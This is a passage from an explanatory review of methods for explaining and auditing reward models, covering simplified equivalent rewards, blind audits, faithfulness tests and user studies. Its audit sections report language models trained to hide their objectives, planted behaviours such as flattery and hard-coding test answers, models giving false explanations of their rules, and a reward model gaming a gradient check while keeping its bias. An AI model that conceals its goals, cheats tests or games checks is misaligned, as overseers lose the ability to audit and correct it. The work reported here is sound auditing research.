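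Jenner and Gleave use this freedom to find their simpler equivalent reward with a program that adjusts the potentials. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the values in the bottom row of the table, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The program uses only the reward model's outputs, so it works with any kind of reward model.

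The original reward is simpler than version 1 by the first measure, and version 2 is simpler than both. Version 2 gives no reward for correct moves and a small penalty for each mistake, which is easy to read but isn't how the designer described the task. The simplest equivalent reward may therefore look unfamiliar even when nothing is wrong.

Jenner and Gleave disguised simple rewards on 10 by 10 grids with three kinds of shaping, and the program recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from simulated preferences remained noisy, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. In mountain car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise shows real errors in the learned rewards, so it could be useful to an auditor. They judged readability from the pictures and did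 not test readers.

Two rewards that count as equivalent because they have the same best policy may not be equally easy to learn from, so a policy trained on the displayed version could behave differently from one trained on the original.

### Auditing a model that hides its objective

All these tests examine the reward. Marks and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether people could discover a trained language model's goal when the model had learned to hide it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to conceal these beliefs.

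Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much any particular tool contributed, and the teams couldn't repeat the test once they knew the answer.

*Diff Mining* later examined the same model by comparing its next-token scores before and after fine-tuning. The most affected tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. They also included "AI", which pointed to the common theme.

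Researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents to make the tests repeatable. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

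Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best results came from tools that don't look inside the model. One of these uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

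Interpretability tools helped only with some models. When the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. With the stronger training, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8. One of the outside tools reached 15.

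Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent didn't use it. One model cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Better tools alone may therefore not be enough, and human auditors might make better use of the same evidence.

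Interpretability should matter most when a model does not honestly explain its decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. Each rule used one to four of ten pieces of information, such as the level of oversight or whether logging was on. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and others confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted further decisions.

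When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which information determines the answer, while the other tools mostly show which information is present.

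The benefit also depends on which behaviour testers are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models. Three interpretability methods helped to find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find. Researchers planted the behaviour in all these experiments, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the results apply to behaviour that arises naturally.

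Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Anthropic describes a blind audit that includes innocent models. A human auditor and an AI agent examine three models that sabotage the company's internal work and two that don't, and must identify the saboteurs. The saboteurs don't try to conceal what they do, so this is a basic check of the audit rather than a test against a deceptive model.

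### The reward is not the policy

The chocolate example shows that explaining the reward model is not enough to audit a policy. The fault was in the policy, which had learned false beliefs about reward models, so someone who inspected a real reward model might find no preference for chocolate.

A policy can also go wrong without any concealment, even when its reward is perfect. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent may learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, and the two behaviors earn the same reward until someone moves the coin. An explanation of the reward would correctly show that only the coin counts, but it wouldn't show that the agent had learned to run to the right.

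A faulty reward doesn't always ruin the policy, either. The Feeding robots still succeeded 60.3% of the time, and a policy that never moved the spoon behind the patient's head would not reveal the fault. Retraining with a different algorithm or a more mobile arm could expose it.

The table sets common faults against the tests that can reveal them.

| Fault | Preference labels and benchmarks | Watching the policy | Explaining or probing the reward model |
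|---|---|---|---|
| The reward relies on a feature that accompanies the right one (people and dogs) | Only with pairs that separate the two | Yes, if the policy meets a case that separates them | Yes, if the tester knows what should count |
| The reward uses the right feature wrongly in unfamiliar states (the spoon) | Only with pairs from those states | Yes, if the policy goes there | Yes, if the tester asks about those states |
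| The reward favours a superficial trait, such as length | Only if some worse answers have the trait | Yes, if the judges don't share the preference | Yes, with careful rewrites |
| A misleading view fooled the annotators (the hand in front of the camera) | Not if the test labels rely on the same view | Yes, from another angle | Possibly, but predictions of the labels will look correct |
| The reward is good but policy training failed | No | Yes, but not the cause | Helps to rule out the reward as the cause |
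| The reward is good but the policy learned another goal (CoinRun) | No | Yes, in changed situations | No |
| The policy hides its objective | No | Sometimes, with varied prompts or tools that examine the policy's internals | No |

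## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is good?

An explanation can succeed in one way and fail in another. The coffee robot's message, for example, leaves out most of the reward but may still help someone choose. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to test: whether the explanation is faithful, whether it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, whether a person can use it to predict the reward model's scores, whether it improves a decision, and how much time and effort it takes. Each of these needs its own test, and any of the tests can give misleading results.

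### Deleting the important parts

A common test of faithfulness is to delete the inputs that an attribution marks as most important. If the attribution is right, this should lower the score more than deleting other inputs would.

Suppose the padded answer about boiling water scores 2.0. An auditor deletes the ten words that a tool rated highest, and the score falls to 0.6. When the auditor instead deletes ten random words from the original answer, the score falls to 0.8. Most of the drop therefore comes from turning the answer into broken English, which the reward model rarely saw in training. Only the 0.2-point difference between the two scores supports the tool's choice of words.

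Random deletion is an imperfect control because removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing an adjective, so a tool that marked all the verbs might pass the test. Deletion can also miss something the model uses. If two sentences both give the temperature, deleting either one may leave the score unchanged. Rewriting the answer keeps the text natural but has its own side effects, which is why RATE rewrites twice.

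### Removing states and training again

Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, avoid broken inputs by deleting training data instead. Their reward model turns each state s into a list of numbers e(s) and also gives it an importance weight a(s). The total for a segment is

G = θ · Σ a(s) e(s)

where θ is a learned list of weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then compares the totals of two segments. Two penalties keep most importance weights near zero and make those of neighbouring states similar, on the assumption that a few short episodes decide most preferences.

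To test the importance weights, the researchers took recordings of expert behaviour in four simulated robot tasks. They removed the 10% of steps with the largest weights, trained an agent to imitate the rest, and measured its performance. They then repeated the test with larger shares removed, up to 40%, and compared the results with removing steps at random. Random removal had almost no effect on three of the robots. The fourth, Ant, performed about 10% worse when 40% of the data was removed. Removing the steps with the largest weights lowered performance on all four tasks, and on three of them removing just 10% caused a large drop. A program supplied all the preference labels.

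The agents clearly needed the steps that the method picked out. That isn't quite the same as faithfulness, because the test measures which steps an expert needs, not what the reward model responds to. For example, the reward model for the Reacher arm rewarded joint speed. A faithful explanation would have marked the fast movements, but an imitator might have done well without them, so the explanation could have failed the test despite being accurate.

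The formula gives a similar reason for doubt, because a state's importance weight alone is not its contribution to the score. A state with an importance weight of 2 and a θ · e(s) of 0.5 adds 1.0 to the total, and so does a state with a weight of 0.5 and a θ · e(s) of 2. Zhang and Kashima also removed steps by the size of their learned reward, which is closer to that contribution, and found this less effective overall. (Their text and figure caption are inconsistent about which robots it affected.) But the size of a reward is a poor measure too, since preference labels don't fix its zero point.

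Zhang and Kashima looked at the most important state in each of 60 segments from the Atari game BeamRider and judged about three quarters of these states to be critical to the game. In 8.3% they saw only a flickering screen, which they counted as a failure. But the screen also flickers when a ship explodes, so the reward model may have learned to respond to flicker. If so, the explanation correctly showed a flaw in the reward model.

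### Randomising the model

Another check replaces some or all of the reward model's weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. This removes what the model learned from the preference labels, so an explanation of what it learned should change. If a heat map of a game still outlines the same objects, it may show little more than the edges in the image.

With a language reward model, an auditor can start by randomising only the reward head, which leaves the model's knowledge of language intact. The auditor can also train a second reward model on shuffled labels. If a tool still reports that this second model rewards politeness, that finding must come from the tool's built-in assumptions or chance patterns in the data, because the shuffled labels contain no such preference.

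Passing the randomisation test proves little, since a tool that produced random heat maps would also give different maps for a trained and a random network. A failure can mislead too. Most of a Pong screen is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, so the two networks' maps will look alike, with colour only on the ball, the paddles and the score. The auditor should compare only the pixels that can differ, and keep the signs of their attributions.

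Stability tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed of Kernel SHAP's sampling, and check that the explanation stays the same. A tool that gave the same explanation for every answer would get a perfect score. Instability also isn't always a fault. In the aircraft reward tree, jets at altitudes of 51 and 49 fall into different leaves, so a faithful explanation has to change abruptly between them.

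### Planting a fault

Testers can also train a reward model with a known fault and see whether a tool finds it, as AuditBench did with language models that had hidden behaviours. They could, for instance, reverse some preference labels so that the longer answer is preferred. This comes closest to having a known right answer, but only if the reward model learned the intended fault. It may have ignored the reversed labels, or learned to reward bullet points because the longer answers had more of them. Testers should first confirm the fault on pairs of answers that differ only in length.

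A tool that always reports a length bias would find a planted length bias too. Testers can guard against lucky guesses by planting a fault nobody would think of, such as a preference for answers whose second sentence begins with a T, and by including models with no planted fault. Suppose a tool reports a length bias in 90% of the reward models that have one and in 20% of those that don't. If one model in ten has the bias, the tool will correctly flag 9 out of 100 models and wrongly flag 18, so two in three of its warnings will be false. A test with only faulty models would measure the 90% detection rate but not the rate of false warnings.

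### Can people predict the reward?

People who understand an explanation should be able to predict what the reward model will prefer. But they can often do so without the explanation. If a reward model agrees with ordinary taste on 80 out of 100 pairs of answers, someone who ignores the explanation and picks the better answer gets 80% right. An explanation that helps with 12 of the other 20 pairs raises this to 92%. Testing only on those 20 pairs, which are also the ones an auditor cares about, would show the improvement more clearly, from 0% to 60%.

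In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT tested a broad range of ways to explain rewards to people, including direct statements of the reward and abstractions, which group related features. As rewards included more features, people's workload rose and their understanding fell. Direct statements worked well at every level of complexity, but giving people all or nearly all of the reward increased their workload. Abstractions were the next most effective, and with complex rewards they were associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

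*Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, also varied how many tasks people had to do at once while they received the explanation, and how many robots were in the team. Together, the experiments suggest the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise when they suited the task and the user. People rated the scenarios with more robots more favourably, perhaps because each robot's plan was simpler.

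A later study, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), replaced hand-made abstractions with ones that a program generated. Each square of a 5 by 5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. The study measured each map's complexity and distortion. Complexity is how much information, in bits, the map gives about which square is which. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible reward predictions from the map.

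Take a grid of four squares, with rewards of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row:

| Map | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Two regions, one for each row | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two regions, one for each column | 1 bit | 1 |
| One region | 0 bits | 1 |

The column map is as complex as the row map but useless, because each column contains one good and one bad square. The experiment included maps like this, which grouped the squares by position instead of reward. In a second task, where the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, the unhelpful maps grouped the colours by how much red they contained.

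The researchers measured understanding in two ways. For feature ranking, participants put features in order of importance, and the score is the number of pairwise rankings they share with the true order, divided by the number of different rankings in the two orders combined. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, the two share "A above B" and "A above C" out of four different rankings, for a score of 0.5. For best demonstration, participants drew the best route they could find:

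BD = 1 − (R(best route) − R(participant's route)) / (R(best route) − R(worst route))

If the best route earns 4, the worst earns −4 and the participant's earns 2, the result is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Participants reported their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard six-question survey.

Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey. The researchers excluded six people from the grid survey and two from the colour survey, mostly for failed attention checks or missing answers. The table gives the rank correlations for the two grids.

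| | Random rewards | Rewards that fall with distance from one square |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

In the colour task, distortion was again associated with worse feature ranking, and complexity with a higher workload, but distortion was not significantly related to route quality. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the colour maps were harder to read.

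Participants could read the feature ranking off the map, and a wrong map leads to wrong answers, so the very high correlation for ranking is less impressive than it looks. Results were weaker for the routes, which required participants to apply what they had read. Each grid also had 15 possible maps, so about three people saw each one. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, so nobody had to understand a network trained on preferences.

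Both measures come from Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*. They proposed four ways to measure how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's, and tested them on people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components. Feature alignment concerns which features matter and how much, while policy alignment concerns the behaviour that follows. Both are needed because a tester could rank the Feeding robot's features correctly and still not foresee its behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have since proposed a measure of whether a reward function matches the preferences of the person it is meant to serve.

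### What an explanation costs

An explanation takes time to produce and effort to read, and may use up attention needed for the comparison. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, explanations in experiments with hard tasks were often as hard to understand as the task itself. People then have little reason to check the explanation instead of doing the task or trusting the AI.

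Workload questionnaires can mislead because people who ignore an explanation don't find it tiring. They also usually measure the effort of one session, not the whole job. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where people taught a robot by demonstration, average workload was 25.6 with an explanation, 28.3 after seeing the robot's own path and 28.1 with no guidance, but none of these differences was significant. Merker and colleagues expect explanations to save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations people need to give, which this study didn't measure.

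A readable reward model can also reduce performance. Policies trained with Zhang and Kashima's reward model had a higher average score than those trained with an ordinary one on ten of 17 datasets and a lower one on seven, and many of the gaps were smaller than the standard errors. This suggests little or no loss overall, though Zhang and Kashima suspect that their method does worse when rewards are frequent.

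### Does it improve a decision?

Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, examined work published between 2017 and 2025. They distinguish two kinds of methods. Constructive methods state an explanation outright, such as a sentence saying why a car braked. Supportive methods give people pictures or text, such as a heat map of the road, from which to work out the reason themselves. They found that researchers rarely measured whether either kind improved people's decisions. Wells and Bednarz had complained of a lack of user studies in an earlier review of 25 studies.

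Some experiments measure more than opinions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. That group also had the most to look at, so the experiment can't show whether the content of the explanations helped or the extra material made people study the game more closely.

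Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could tell if their feedback had made an agent better, a judgement that matters directly in training with human feedback. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and corrected its moves. The program then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. Participants knew the new policy could be better or worse than the old one. Three of the four groups saw the two policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw them on the board they had just given feedback on, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The fourth group received only a notice that the agent had changed.

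Seeing the board with the largest difference made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, particularly when it had made the agent worse. It also made them less likely to assume that feedback always helps. Such a test should score harmful updates separately. If 70% of updates are improvements, someone who accepts every update is right 70% of the time, and the error shows up only in the results for harmful updates.

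Two groups saw the same kind of display and differed only in how informative the board was, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the content. But the program used the true reward to find the most informative board, and a developer who had the true reward wouldn't need to ask people. The board where two policies differ most can also be unrepresentative. If a new policy scores 1 point more on 17 boards and 6 points less on the eighteenth, it is better by 0.6 points on average, yet participants would see only the board where it is worse.

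### Why satisfaction and trust are weak evidence

People can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so their ratings mostly reflect how plausible it seems. They would probably have given the misleading highlight on "100 °C" good ratings. The explanations people prefer also aren't always the ones that help them, as with the coffee message.

Trust ratings have a different problem, since more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. Suppose an explanation raises average trust from 4 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and does so equally for good and bad agents. People have then become more confident but no better at telling the two apart. A useful explanation would raise trust in good agents and lower it in bad ones, which might leave the average unchanged.

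Solomon and colleagues also used a more demanding measure. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, and their bonus depended on the score, so misplaced trust cost them money. But the choice also depends partly on how well people think they can play, since a poor player may sensibly let a mediocre agent play instead.

### A comparison that would isolate the content

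An explanation changes more than what annotators know. It also makes them look at the screen for longer, suggests that somebody considers the task important, and may point their eyes towards one part of a clip. To separate these effects from the content, an experiment would assign annotators at random to four groups that judge the same pairs of clips:

- The first group sees a true explanation.
- The second sees an empty one of the same length and layout, such as general facts about the game.
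- The third sees a false one, such as the heat map from a different pair.
- The fourth sees none.

Everyone is assigned the same goal, so the researchers can tell which labels are correct. Suppose 70% of labels are correct without an explanation, 74% with an empty one, 80% with a true one and 62% with a false one. Four points of the true explanation's ten-point advantage would then come from having something to read, and six from its content. The result for the false explanation would show how much less accurate people's labels become when the tool is wrong. If true and false explanations both led to 80%, the content would have contributed nothing.

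Such an experiment is feasible but requires many labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 80%, each group needs about 770 independent labels, and more in practice because labels from the same person resemble each other. At five seconds a comparison, collecting 770 labels takes just over an hour of work.

Besides measuring label accuracy, researchers would train several reward models and policies on each group's labels and compare how the policies behave, since Tien and colleagues found that reward models with slightly different accuracy can produce very different policies. The same rule should turn every group's labels into rewards, which wasn't the case in the coffee study. *Robots That Know What to Ask* did compare rewards learned with and without a special weighting, and the explanations led to better rewards when combined with the weighting.

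None of these studies makes the whole comparison. Sanneman and colleagues come closest on content, because some of their maps were as complex as the helpful ones but followed the wrong feature, and a map with a single region is effectively empty. But their participants answered questions about a known reward and didn't give preferences that an agent could learn from.

### Grading by a language model

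Tests with people are slow, so some researchers have a language model grade explanations. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave language models attributions from Integrated Gradients and had them explain the actions of agents that balance a pole or land a spacecraft. People and a language model then graded the explanations for soundness (whether the reasoning is logical) and fidelity (whether it matches the attributions). Their grades agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.88.

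This agreement shows that the language model can stand in for the human graders, but it doesn't show that either can tell what the agent computes. Fidelity here means how well an explanation matches the attributions. As the walking robot example showed, a different baseline can move the whole score from one input to another. An explanation that was faithful to the old attributions would then get a low grade, even though the agent hadn't changed.

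### When the test becomes the target

Once researchers can score explanations automatically, they can also train systems to get high scores. Belouadah and colleagues had a language model repeatedly criticise and revise its explanation while another scored each version for soundness, fidelity and fluent language. They kept the version with the highest score. With larger models, this raised soundness by an average of 23% and fidelity by 17% over a single attempt. Rewarding fluency has a drawback, though, because fluent writing also makes a wrong explanation more convincing.

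Training can also raise a model's score on a test of explanations without making its explanations much better in general. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on annotators' comments mostly learned to give the kind of reasons found in those comments. RewardExplainer's higher pass rates may reflect a similarly narrow improvement, because its training used nearly the same test as its grading.

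A reward model could learn to pass a test while keeping the fault that the test is meant to detect. Suppose it adds 1 point to every answer longer than 100 words, and developers penalise it whenever a gradient shows that length matters. If the model learns a very steep step at 100 words, the gradient at 150 words is almost zero and the penalty disappears. The model still rewards length, and cutting the 150-word answer to 90 words would reveal this by removing the extra point.

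The usual remedy is to hold back some tests and use them only at the end. This works well against memorised answers, but it helps less when the held-back tests have the same weakness as the ones used in training, so at least one of them should be of a different kind, like the shortened answer in this example. Held-back tests also become less reliable once developers use them to choose between versions of a tool. If 20 versions would each pass half of all possible tests, the best of them would pass about 55% of the same 300 tests by chance alone. A developer who picks that version needs a fresh set of tests to estimate its true pass rate, which is still 50%.
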